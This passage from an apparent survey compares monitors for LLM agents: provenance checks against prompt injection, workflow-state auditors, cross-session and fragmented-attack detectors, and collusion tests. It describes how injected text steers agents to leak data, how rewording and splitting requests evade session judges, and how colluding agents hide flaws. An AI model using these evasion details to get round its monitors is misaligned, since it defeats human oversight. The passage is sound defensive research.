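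One of the eleven tests gives a warning when an argument comes from a tool that never supplied that argument in earlier harmless sessions. This could distinguish session A from session B if past emails had often quoted web pages but never the payroll system. However, the test stores only tool names, so it gives no warning if the agent opens the payroll file with a general file reader that has supplied email text before.

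Sequeira and colleagues collected 5,380 recorded sessions from seven agents, including 2,081 successful attacks. The version with the classifier blocked 96.8% of the attacks and needed the judge for only 3.1% of decisions. On the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, which were not in its training data, it blocked 90.9% of attacks.

On the larger collection, the judge alone did about as well as the full system. With a carefully tuned prompt, it blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless sessions. With an untuned prompt, these figures fell to 75.5% and 82.0%. The provenance checks therefore make the system less dependent on the wording of one prompt. They also cut the average delay per session from 2.4 seconds for the judge alone to 0.07 seconds for the full system.

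### Influence without copying

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to find links that leave no matching text. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the record after a session has ended, so it can explain a leak but not prevent one. For each consequential call, it tests whether content from an untrusted source reached the arguments:

1. It looks for a unique marker that it attached to the content when the agent read it.
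2. It measures how much text the source and the argument share.
3. It compares their meaning, using lists of numbers that a language model computes from each text.
4. It repeats this comparison with small pieces of the source, since one planted sentence has little effect on the meaning of a long page.

If all of these fail, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text in the record and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision. NeuroTaint doesn't run the agent again, so the answer is a second model's prediction.

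Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source was meant to influence the final call. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Links found (of 200) | 187 | 108 |
| Links missed | 13 | 92 |
| Links invented (in 200 scenarios without one) | 16 | 106 |
| Links found across sessions or agents (of 30) | 28 | 5 |
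| Links found where the source only affected the decision (of 40) | 37 | 17 |

NeuroTaint can follow data across sessions because it saves the labels along with whatever the agent stores in its memory. This makes it useful against attacks spread over several days.

FIDES is a weak standard of comparison here. A program that reported a link in every scenario would score 0.667, well above FIDES. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which may reflect how Cai and colleagues adapted it. Its designers also intended it to enforce rules on labels during a session, not to reconstruct which text a model used.

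In 14 of the harmless scenarios, the source and the final message shared a topic, but the message didn't come from the source. NeuroTaint reported a link in all 14. In seven of its 13 misses, the agent had rewritten the content several times. Relying on similarity of meaning can therefore miss a real link after repeated rewriting, and it can also report a false one when two texts share a topic. For example, an email about general salary trends could look as though it came from the payroll file.

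The correct answers in this test are also uncertain. Cai and colleagues labeled each scenario by what it was designed to cause, because nobody could observe what the model had used. When they ran the same scenarios with Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They suggest that the stronger model often resisted the attack before making the final call. In those runs there was no link to find, but NeuroTaint's failure to report one still counted as a miss.

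*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor, which records refused calls as well as tool results, because a refusal can also influence what an agent does next.

### The price of an unknown origin

Each system needs a rule for values whose origin it can't establish. The table shows these rules and how much harmless work each system lost in tests. The losses also have other causes, such as wrong roles and strict policies.

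| System | If the origin is unknown | Effect on harmless work |
|---|---|---|
| PACT | Give the value low trust | AgentDojo tasks completed with GPT-4o-mini fell from 59.8% to 46.4% |
| PACE, path check alone | Create an entry with no history | AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 76.8% to 13.6% |
| PACE, complete | Do the same, and check the user's permission | AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 76.8% to 67.2% |
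| Agent-Sentry, with classifier | Treat the source as hostile; unclear cases go to the judge | Blocked 3.6% of harmless sessions in its own collection and 35.6% on unseen tasks |
| NeuroTaint | Ask whether the call would have happened anyway | Blocks nothing, because it runs afterward |

How much PACE reduces task performance varies widely with the tasks. On the full set of eight benchmarks, task scores fell by at most three percentage points. But on a sample of 60 AgentDyn cases, the share of tasks completed fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

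Agent-Sentry raises false alarms because its training sessions differ from typical AgentDojo tasks. A typical AgentDojo user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the account number comes from an untrusted file with the user's consent. In the training sessions, most users gave at least one such detail themselves, so a legitimate payment to an account from a file looks like an injection to the monitor. Even the judge can't reliably detect a forged invoice that looks exactly like a real one. The paper's headline result, 95.1% of harmless sessions allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, comes from rules that Sequeira and colleagues fitted and tested on the same sessions. On sessions left out of the fitting, the figures were 87.1% and 93.2%.

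PACT also blocks some work on such tasks, because it doesn't let a file supply a recipient without confirmation. Still, on the three strongest of five models, agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks with PACT and 28.9% to 30.9% with CaMeL. Both stopped every attack on these models, but this is weak evidence, because only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded on each model without a monitor. For the other two models, the paper gives the share of attacks PACT stopped as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another, a difference of one attack. In a week of ordinary use, PACT blocked 13 attacks and none of 267 harmless calls. Setting up the contracts for 15 tools took 75 minutes.

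PACT gives text of unknown origin low trust, which prevents its use as a recipient but not in the body of an email, where external text is allowed. If the agent rewrites the payroll data so thoroughly that PACT finds no match, low trust alone won't stop the email. To protect the payroll file, the monitor would have to treat any text of unknown origin as possibly coming from that file once the agent has read it. It would then allow the price list in session B only if the agent copied the list closely enough for the monitor to match it to its source.

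## Same final action, different history: LatentRiskBench

Few of the tests so far pair each attack with a closely matching harmless session. LatentRiskBench, a benchmark by Cong and colleagues, does this for 100 risky sessions from office work, and both sessions in each pair end in the same action.

Older benchmarks contain few such cases. Cong and colleagues sorted 5,036 risky items from seven of them by where the decisive evidence appears. Only 73 items required a monitor to work out the *workflow state*, meaning facts such as who has approved an update, what a draft contains and where a message is going. In AgentDojo, one item in 27 required this.

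In one LatentRiskBench pair, a user asks an agent to apply a spring-sale promotion to a product. The agent opens the product's workspace, prepares the update, checks its review status and publishes it. The company's policy requires approval before publication. The update has that approval in the benign session but not in the risky one.

This pair belongs to the authorization group, one of four groups of 25 pairs. The table shows an example from each group and the detection results explained below.

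| What makes the action risky | Risky session | Benign twin | Caught from the final action alone | Caught with the workflow state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated content | A form for a marketing partner combines customers' identities with their purchases | The form has only group statistics | 2 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Destination | An order notice goes to the wrong contact | It goes to the customer's verified contact | 3 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
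| Authorization | A promotion goes live without approval | It has approval | 1 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Shifted goal | The user wanted new banner text, but the agent saves a change to another store setting | The agent changes only the banner text | 3 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

### Nine percent and 96 percent

Cong and colleagues compared two judges, both running on the small model GPT-4o-mini in the main test. The action-only judge received the policies and the final action with its arguments. The other, which they call the auditor, also received the user's request, the earlier steps, and records such as approvals and sensitivity labels. They prompted it to rebuild the workflow state before judging the action.

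The action-only judge caught 9 of the 100 violations (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), and the auditor caught 96 (90% to 98%). Both caught all 24 control cases, in which the final action itself reveals the violation. Other models gave similar results.

| Model | Caught from the final action alone | Caught by the auditor | Benign twins the auditor allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 96% | 94% |
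| GPT-4o | 13% | 93% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9% | 88% | 92% |

A high detection rate means little if the judge also flags the harmless twins. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on harmless runs from the flag rate on the faulty runs made from them. By this measure, the auditor scored 90 points with GPT-4o-mini (96 − 6). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it caught the most violations but also flagged 18% of the twins, so it had the lowest score, 79.

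The action-only judge receives the same input for both members of a pair, so it should score zero, and its 9% doesn't reflect real detection.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, calculate how much a monitor loses by ignoring the history. Let p(H, A) be the probability that action A complies with the policy after history H. Suppose the monitor estimates this probability and we measure its mean squared error. Leaving out the history raises the lowest achievable error by

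E[Var(p(H, A) | A)].

In a set of perfectly matched pairs, p is 0 after one history and 1 after the other, so the variance is 1/4. A monitor that always output 50% would have the same squared error.

### Remembering a fact or looking it up

The 87-point gap doesn't measure memory alone, because the auditor also receives records that the action-only judge lacks. In all four examples in the first table, the decisive fact still exists when the agent takes the final action, so a monitor with no memory could look up the approval, the recipient, the contents of the form or the pending change. A lookup wouldn't help in sessions A and B from the first section, because the monitor has to know which document the agent took the text from.

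The earlier steps probably contained enough evidence on their own in most cases. Cong and colleagues had two people label 148 items without seeing the auditor's verdicts. For the state-dependent cases, these annotators saw the earlier steps but not the separate records. The auditor flagged 92% of the sessions the annotators considered violations and cleared 92% of those they considered harmless.

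Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83 on these cases and 0.88 overall. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.90. The auditor was too strict on a separate set of short sessions, clearing only 73% of the harmless ones.

### Access without use

Cong and colleagues also tested several guardrails, which are monitors that block or correct risky actions. The table shows the share of state-dependent violations that remained with each guardrail.

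| Guardrail | Violations left |
|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 100% |
| Rules for single steps | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe text | 100% |
| Rules that can read the earlier steps | 92% |
| Language model that judges the current action | 67% |
| GuardAgent | 39% |

The rules in the fourth row had access to the history but did not rebuild the workflow state, and they missed nearly everything. GuardAgent did much better. It uses a language model to turn written safety rules into a plan and then into code, which it runs on the agent's inputs and logs (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). In a hospital, for example, the code can compare the databases an agent wants to read with those the user's role permits. GuardAgent extracts some facts from the record but has no fixed list of facts to look for.

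This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rebuilding the state. The guardrail in the fourth row also uses fixed rules, while the auditor uses a language model, and a rule about missing approvals might have caught many of the authorization cases. A fairer test would give a language model all the earlier steps without asking it to rebuild the state. Cong and colleagues ran such a test and report that the model did not close the gap, but they give no figures.

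The guardrail percentages may also be based on fewer cases than the paper indicates. The rule-based guardrail let through 17% of violations in the 30 short cases, 50% in the 24 control cases and 92% in the state-dependent cases. With 100 state-dependent cases, the overall figure would be 71%, but the paper reports 50%, which fits 24 cases. The other rows in the table also fit 24. With 24 cases, the 95% intervals would be about 74% to 98% for the rules and 22% to 59% for GuardAgent, so the difference would still be clear.

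The language model in the fifth row probably received some context beyond the current action. Without that context, it should have blocked about a third of the benign twins too, but 96% of harmless tasks succeeded with it in place.

### The same history, presented differently

Other experiments keep the model fixed and change how it receives or examines the history. Mohammadi planted faults in recorded sessions of a customer-support agent, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check. In 200 cases the agent's final reply stayed the same, so only the earlier steps contained evidence of the fault. A model with 14 billion parameters, given every step, scored 69 points on the paired measure when asked only about the reply and 100 when told to check each step.

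Most of the improvement here came from access to the steps, since a judge that sees only the reply scores zero. Even when told to check each step, the model did not reliably catch invented promises. When Mohammadi added one of four such promises to the reply in other sessions, the model always flagged one of them but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 cases.

In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested extraction more directly. They trained small models to decide whether an airline's agent could proceed with an action, needed to verify something first, or had to refuse. The extracted state listed the user's request, the facts found so far, the applicable rule and the type of action. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three decisions, for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Length is in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes.

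| Input | Average length | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 2,118 tokens | 0.283 | 0.298 |
| Transcript and applicable rule | 2,143 tokens | 0.435 | 0.548 |
| Extracted state, including the rule | 185 tokens | 0.603 | 0.456 |

The smaller model did best with the extracted state, although it was less than a tenth as long as the transcript. The larger model did better with the full transcript and the rule. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having the right rule. The setup also cut inputs off at 2,048 tokens, so the longer transcripts probably lost some evidence.

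A stronger language model did the extraction by reading each transcript, and it had the benchmark's own statement of the applicable rule. The small model's advantage may therefore partly reflect the stronger model's work. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein did not measure the cost of this step or how mistakes in it would affect the decision.

A checklist is a lighter way to direct a model's reading. Kang and colleagues' monitor, PolicyGuard, reads the whole conversation before each action that changes something. One version also receives a list of requirements for the tool being called, such as "the user confirmed the booking", and must mark each as met or not met. Kang and colleagues compared this version with the same monitor using only the policy text, counting how many of 50 airline tasks an agent completed correctly in all four attempts. With the checklist, the number rose from 24 to 29 for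 GPT 5.4, from 37 to 39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 25 to 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences are too small to be conclusive.

People may also benefit from assembled evidence. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny agents' actions. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a planted note leads it to copy raw invoice rows into the file. One group of reviewers saw the events in a chronological log, while another saw the same facts with a sentence connecting the raw rows to the file about to be sent.

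Reviewers with the log approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions, and those with the connecting sentence approved 29. After adjustment, the approval rate with the sentence was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Reviewers who saw only a short description of the action approved 66, so seeing the facts mattered more than how they were arranged.

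### Cases chosen to fit the auditor

The results of 9% and 96% partly reflect how Cong and colleagues selected cases. They kept a case only if the final action looked harmless or ambiguous by itself, no single earlier step exposed the violation, and the rebuilt workflow state revealed it. They acknowledge that the difficulty of these cases comes partly from this design. The benchmark can therefore show that a monitor misses such violations, but not how common they are in real work.

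LatentRiskBench also fixes the relevant facts in advance. The auditor's prompt lists accumulated content, destination, authorization and goal alignment, the same four factors that make the sessions risky. A designer who knows the rules beforehand can likewise choose a small session state that is enough to enforce them. The benchmark doesn't test violations that depend on facts nobody anticipated.

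The auditor also scores the guardrails, so a guardrail can get credit for a violation that the auditor overlooks. The human labels suggest that such errors are uncommon, but Cong and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out a bias shared by language models.

### A deployed marketing agent

To see whether the same problem arises in practice, Cong and colleagues audited four weeks of work by an online retailer's marketing agent, which drafts promotional copy, reads sales and customer data, and transfers campaigns to a marketing platform. The agent looked safe by conventional measures, completing 92% of its tasks with a violation rate of 8%. But the auditor measured the remaining risk at 61%, and 49 percentage points of detection depended on the workflow state. In one typical case, internal pricing information got into a draft, which the agent then sent to the outside platform.

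The measures differ partly because the 8% includes only harmful outcomes that occurred, while the auditor also counts final actions that would have broken a policy, such as sending a draft that is still inside the company. Cong and colleagues replayed flagged actions in a test environment and counted an action only if fixed rules confirmed it was a violation. But each replay started from the state the auditor had rebuilt, so a mistake in that state could carry over into the replay. The paper doesn't give the number of sessions audited, which makes the 61% hard to interpret.

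### Rebuilding the state or keeping it up to date

The audit took a median of 430 milliseconds and cost about $0.0028 per action, though 5% of checks took 1.9 seconds or more. GuardAgent took 510 milliseconds and cost $0.0032. The guardrail whose rules cover earlier steps took 31 milliseconds. Cong and colleagues suggest running the auditor before actions with outside effects and checking less risky ones afterward.

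At each check, the auditor rebuilds the workflow state from the earlier steps. A monitor can instead extract and store the relevant facts as events happen. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) keeps such facts in a separate ledger, which it uses to inform the agent and to check its actions.

The monitor from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues records each file's origins and merges them much as PACT does for single values. In the invoice example, this lets it connect the outgoing file to the raw rows without rereading the session. A check takes a median of 24 milliseconds and needs no language model.

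The monitor caught 69 of 80 test violations that were made from 16 templates and depended on earlier steps. It caught 48 without the links between files, 16 without any accumulated state, and 51 with part of the event record missing.

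## Fifty saved messages against the full log: CSTM-Bench

A monitor that starts afresh with each session lacks the evidence to detect an attack spread over several. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) describe fraudsters who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Separate requests for a cover letter and for help with interview questions each look harmless. Brown and colleagues therefore propose that companies offering a model keep a buffer of each account's past requests and replies, though attackers may try to evade this by switching accounts.

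*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares a buffer of up to 50 messages with the complete log. It uses the Cross-Session Threat Memory Benchmark (CSTM-Bench), which Azarafrooz released in April 2026.

### Attacks spread over two dozen sessions

Each scenario in CSTM-Bench is a series of sessions with an agent that has a written policy, such as managing software deployments "within approved runbooks only". The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, each of a different type. In one, a user asks an agent which data it can reach, has it read and summarize a configuration file, and then asks it to send the result to an outside address, all in separate sessions. In another, a "mosaic" attack, the user collects many harmless answers that together reveal something sensitive, such as a company's internal structure. Attack scenarios average 26 messages, about four of which belong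 to the attack.

The benchmark also includes 28 harmless scenarios. Half contain ordinary work. The other 14 are harder because they resemble attacks. Seven of these have a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request, and seven split an instruction between agents working in parallel. The users ask only for things the policy allows.

Nearly every session has only one message, so "across sessions" here means across separate messages. The benchmark also covers only messages sent to the agent, not text the agent fetches, such as a vendor's page with instructions to copy all invoices to a second address.

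A second data set contains the same scenarios, but many of the attack sessions are reworded so that each looks harmless on its own. The harmless scenarios are identical in both sets.

### Three ways to read the same sessions

Azarafrooz tested three readers, all of which use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and receive the agent's policy:

- The session judge reads each session alone. If it flags any session, the whole scenario counts as flagged.
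- The full-log reader receives every message in chronological order and gives one verdict on the scenario.
- The buffer reader receives the messages that a ranking rule has kept, with the most unusual first, and also gives one verdict.

The full-log and buffer readers gave their verdicts after the last message, so their results measure whether they recognized an attack afterward. This is easier to arrange than stopping an attack before the harmful action.

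### How the ranking rule works

The rule compares each message with examples of acceptable requests. For each policy, a language model writes at least 20 sentences, some that comply with it and some that violate it. A second model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The rule fits a bell-shaped distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to the embeddings of the compliant sentences.

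When a message with embedding x arrives, the rule computes how far it lies from those examples, relative to how much they vary among themselves:

s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The message's weight is the amount by which this exceeds a threshold τ:

w(x) = max(0, s(x) − τ).

The threshold comes from the compliant sentences and is set so that about 90% of them fall below it. The buffer is then updated in three steps:

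1. **Admit.** If the weight is above zero, the message enters the buffer. Otherwise the rule discards it.
2. **Merge.** If the buffer now holds more than 50 entries, the rule merges the two with the smallest value of (distance between embeddings)² / (sum of weights). The new entry has their combined weight, but the reader receives only the text of the heavier one.
3. **Sort.** The rule orders the entries by weight, from highest to lowest.

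Because the merging formula divides the squared distance between two messages by the sum of their weights, it favors merging suspicious messages. Suppose one pair has weights of 3 and 1 and a squared distance of 0.2, and another has weights of 0.5 each and a squared distance of 0.1. The first pair has a value of 0.05 and the second 0.1, so the rule merges the first, more suspicious pair, although its messages are less alike.

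The rule scores each message by itself, so it discards one that sounds entirely ordinary even when that message completes an attack. Sorting by weight also removes the order of events, which rules like the earlier one about approved contracts depend on.

### What each reader caught

| Reader | Attacks caught, original wording (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded (of 26) | Ordinary harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) | Hard harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) |
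|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Buffer | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The session judge caught every attack in the first data set, so none of them required memory across sessions. It also raised the most false alarms, partly because one flagged session is enough to flag a whole scenario. A harmless scenario has roughly 17 sessions. If errors were independent, wrongly flagging about 1.4% of the sessions in the 14 ordinary scenarios would be enough to flag 3 of those scenarios.

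The session judge's result on the second data set was largely determined in advance, because the rewording was designed to get past that judge. The full-log reader's drop from 23 to 13 is more informative, since the rewording did not target this reader and the log still contained details, such as file names and web addresses, that could link the sessions.

In 14 of the 26 reworded attacks, the session judge still flagged at least one session. It flagged none in the other 12, so a monitor had to connect several sessions to catch them. The following breakdown comes from Azarafrooz's lists of missed attacks.

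| Reworded attacks | Caught from the full log | Caught from the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one session still flagged alone (14) | 8 | 13 |
| No session flagged alone (12) | 5 | 6 |

On the attacks that test memory across sessions, the buffer reader caught only one more than the full-log reader. Most of the buffer's advantage therefore comes from attacks that the judge could recognize from a single session.

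### Why less input did better

The full-log reader received every message, because even the longest log took up only 14.8% of the model's million-token context window. The average log took up 5.1%.

Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages lose their effect among many routine ones. In six of the reworded attacks, the session judge flagged a session, but the full-log reader missed the attack even though its prompt included that session. Dilution could explain this, but the session judge also had a different prompt and flagged harmless work more readily, so some of its extra catches may reflect a lower threshold for flagging.

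Since the log and the policy determine what the buffer contains, any advantage of the buffer reflects a weakness in how the model reads.

It's less clear that the buffer helped by holding less. The attack scenarios have between 22 and 40 messages, so the buffer's 50 places never filled up and the rule never had to merge anything. The rule could leave out a message only by not admitting it.

The filter probably admitted most messages. Azarafrooz measured the buffer's *prefix stability*, the share of entries, counted from the top, that stay in place when the next message arrives. It averaged 0.44. Rejecting a message leaves the buffer unchanged, so stability for that step should be 1, which means the filter can have rejected at most 44% of messages. The actual share may be far lower. Inserting a message at a random rank leaves about half of the entries in place, so a filter that admitted everything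 would also average somewhat below 0.5. The filter may have admitted so many messages because it was trained on single sentences, while the messages average about 1,900 tokens, so even harmless ones may look unlike the training examples.

If the filter removed little, the buffer reader did better mainly because of the order of the messages or because of its prompt. Azarafrooz gave the buffer reader different instructions, written for a ranked excerpt, and lists their effect as an open question. To separate the causes, a researcher could give the full-log reader a similar prompt, or give the buffer reader its messages in chronological order.

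### How far to trust the difference

The samples are small. The two readers disagreed on only two attacks in the first data set and eight in the second. Of those eight, the buffer reader caught seven and the full-log reader caught one. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

The fall in false alarms from seven to three is also uncertain. The 95% intervals for the false positive rate are 27% to 73% with the full log and 8% to 48% with the buffer, and the hard scenarios follow only two patterns. Most of the 26 attack types have no harmless counterpart that resembles them, so the test doesn't measure how often the buffer reader would raise false alarms on harmless work that looks like those attacks. The buffer reader raised no false alarms on ordinary scenarios, but its false positive rate there could still be as high as 22%.

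Every reader used the same Claude model and a first-draft prompt, so a different model or a better prompt might change which reader does best. Azarafrooz calls the results directional and says the intervals overlap.

Azarafrooz, the paper's only author, works for Intrinsec AI, which publishes an open-source monitor with a similar ranking rule. The paper mentions a test of a commercial ranker but omits its results. Other researchers can test their own readers on the published scenarios, but Azarafrooz has not released the code for the ranking rule or the evaluation.

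### The attack the buffer missed

In the first data set, the buffer reader missed only "tacit multi-agent collusion", in which several agents each carry out part of a harmful plan. Azarafrooz argues that no buffer of user messages could reveal this attack, because the evidence lies in how the agents' actions fit together. The session judge did flag it, which suggests at least one message looked suspicious by itself. But that judge also flagged nine of the hard harmless scenarios, half of which imitate this attack, so it may have been right by luck. All three readers missed the reworded version.

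The buffer reader missed six other reworded attacks. The full-log reader caught one of them, in which the attacker poses as different people in different sessions. Azarafrooz suggests that the relevant messages no longer ranked among the top 50, but that scenario has only 25 messages. Either the filter rejected the relevant messages, or the reader couldn't connect them once they were out of order.

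Keeping messages from many sessions also gives attackers a new target. Some attack scenarios in CSTM-Bench include messages that look harmless separately but form an instruction when a log joins them, telling the reader to ignore its safety notes. The buffer may also be vulnerable, although Azarafrooz considers it immune. It too passes on the original text, and the ranking rule may well admit an instruction addressed to a reviewer because such an instruction is unusual.

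*ORBIT* tests more directly whether history helps against colluding agents. It compares its myopic monitor, which judges each action alone, with a "guardian" that also receives everything the same agent has done so far. Both use GPT-5 Nano. The agents fixed bugs in shared software, and each condition had 50 runs.

| Attack | No monitor | Myopic monitor | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent hides a security flaw in its work | 72% succeed | 12% | 12% |
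| Two agents make changes that are harmful only together | 30% succeed | 30% | 34% |

In the first attack, history made no difference, probably because the harmful edit looked suspicious by itself. In the second, one agent might remove a safety check and leave a note that other code will perform it, and the other agent then writes that code without the check. The guardian keeps a separate history for each agent, so it never judges the two complete histories together. A joint history might have helped, but *ORBIT* did not test one. The detection instructions that *ORBIT* lists for the two monitors also don't mention collusion.

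History didn't clearly reduce false alarms either. On 50 harmless tasks, the myopic monitor raised 27 at the default threshold and the guardian raised 31.

### Deciding which sessions belong together

CSTM-Bench gives each reader a set of sessions that already belong to one scenario. A deployed monitor has to decide which sessions to combine. It can group them by account, as Brown and colleagues suggest, or look for links in their contents.

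In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) tested the second approach on attacks modeled on 24 reported hacking and fraud campaigns. They split each attack into 4 to 16 requests and sent each request in its own session. Their monitor builds a graph of events, which are tool calls and their results. It links two events if they follow each other in a session, have similar arguments, or mention the same file, web address or machine. A rare name counts for more than a common one, so the monitor does not link two sessions just because both use a temporary folder.

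A neural network that uses these links identified the events belonging to attacks with an F1 score of 0.956. Three conventional classifiers scored between 0.878 and 0.905, which suggests that much of the evidence was in the events themselves rather than in the links. A judge that evaluates single prompts performed near chance by design, because Mehta and colleagues had selected requests that pass it.

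The harmless data may also have made the task easier. The team ran the attacks in a test environment but had a language model invent the logs of the harmless sessions. A classifier could partly learn to recognize invented logs instead of attacks, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of logs may differ in ways they did not measure. Even so, the best network flagged about 5% of harmless events. For one campaign with very few attack events, nearly all of the network's alarms were false, and its F1 score was 0.063.

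### What reordering costs

A monitor that checks every message has to run its reader each time. The computing resources this takes depend on how much text the reader must process from scratch and how much the monitor stores.

When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, and the server can save them. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses the saved results up to the first difference and recomputes everything after it. Azarafrooz therefore puts the fixed instructions and policy first, then the buffer, and the new message last. But if a new entry is inserted third in the buffer, the server can reuse the results for only the first two entries and must reprocess the later ones, even though their text is the same.

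At 1,900 tokens per message, a full buffer of 50 would contain about 95,000 tokens. With a prefix stability of 0.44, the server would reprocess about 28 of the 50 messages, or 53,000 tokens, at each check. A chronological log only grows at the end, so the server would process just the new message. But the saved results for the log take up more memory as it grows, and the model has to draw on all of them when it reads the new message. The buffer limits both, but it is smaller than the log only when the log exceeds 50 messages. The attack scenarios in CSTM-Bench never get that long, so the test doesn't demonstrate a saving.

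Azarafrooz combines detection and stability in one score, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. On the first data set, the full-log reader scores 0.868 and the buffer reader 0.775, although the buffer reader detected attacks more accurately. Azarafrooz considers the comparison invalid because the full-log reader has no buffer and receives a stability of 1 as a placeholder. But a log that only grows at the end keeps its earlier text in place, so a stability of 1 would be about right if the reader ran after every message.

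The monitor could avoid most of the recomputation by keeping the buffer in order of arrival. A new message would go at the end, and earlier entries would change only when the buffer was full and the rule had to merge two of them. This would also preserve the order of events. But the reader would no longer receive the most unusual messages first, and that ordering may partly explain why it did better.

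## What it costs to keep everything

Storing a transcript is far cheaper than having a language model read it repeatedly. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to the transcript. At about four characters per token, the finished transcript takes up 0.8 MB. Ordinary cloud storage costs roughly two cents per gigabyte per month, so a company could keep a million such transcripts for about $16 a month. Screenshots would add to the cost.

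A monitor that rereads the whole transcript at every step processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens.

If it reads only the new step and a 500-token summary of the earlier ones, it processes

200 × (1,000 + 500) = 0.3 million tokens,

which is 67 times less. The gap widens as sessions get longer. Twice as many steps take about four times as many tokens with full rereading, but only twice as many with the summary.

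### What caching changes

A server can cache its results for text it has already processed. If the transcript grows only at the end, the server processes 0.2 million new tokens over 200 steps and reads the other 19.9 million from the cache.

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists prices from August 31, 2026. For Claude Sonnet 5, a million input tokens cost $2.00 without caching, $2.50 if the server also saves the results for five minutes, and $0.20 if it reads them back from the cache. The table applies the list prices of three models to the 200-step session, leaving out the monitor's fixed instructions and short verdicts.

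| What the monitor reads at each step | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, no caching | $40.20 | $201.00 | $201.00 |
| Whole transcript, cached | $4.48 | $22.40 | $7.48 |
| New step and a summary kept by ordinary code | $0.60 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| New step and a summary the model rewrites each time | $1.60 | $8.00 | $8.00 |

With Sonnet 5, caching cuts the cost of full rereading by about 89%. A summary is still cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on whether ordinary code or the model writes it. Code can update flags and counters at almost no cost. If the model rewrites a 500-token summary at every step, it produces 100,000 output tokens over the session, and each output token costs five times as much as an input token.

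With Fable 5.1, rereading the cached transcript is slightly cheaper than having the model maintain a summary until 221 steps, after which the summary is cheaper. Fable 5 costs three times as much to run on the cached transcript because Anthropic charges $1.00 per million tokens for its cache reads, compared with $0.25 for Fable 5.1. A change in one price can therefore change which design is cheaper. For newer models, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Sonnet 5.5 at the same prices as Sonnet 5 for input, output and cache writes, and Fable 5.2 at 20% less than Fable 5.1 for all three.

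These savings depend on the cache lasting until the agent's next step. If an agent spends ten minutes running tests, a five-minute cache expires and the server must process the whole transcript again. If that happened at every step, Sonnet 5 would cost $50.25, more than without caching. Saving to a one-hour cache costs $4.00 per million tokens instead of $2.50, but this raises the cached total only from $4.48 to $4.78.

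A monitor can also save money by running less often. If it checks only every fifth step, rereading the whole session at each check takes 4.1 million tokens instead of 20.1 million. With Sonnet 5, that costs $8.20 without caching or $1.28 with it. An auditor that reads the finished transcript once, at the half-price rate for jobs that can wait, would cost $0.20, but it couldn't block any of the agent's actions.

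### Longer input and worse judgments

Shortening what a monitor reads may improve detection as well as lower the price. In the previous section, a model that received the full log caught fewer of the reworded attacks than one that received up to 50 selected messages, though their prompts and orderings also differed.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) varies length more directly, from 2 to 64 turns. In one condition, each monitor received a single transcript that contained no evidence of which answer was right, so accuracy stayed near chance at every length (49.6% to 50.3%). In another, the monitors received a pair of transcripts and a rule, which gave them enough information to decide. Average accuracy in this condition declined smoothly as the sessions got longer, but no individual monitor followed that curve. Five of the seven monitors coped with long sessions much better than the other two. Those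 two were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in the short-session results predicted which monitors would fail.

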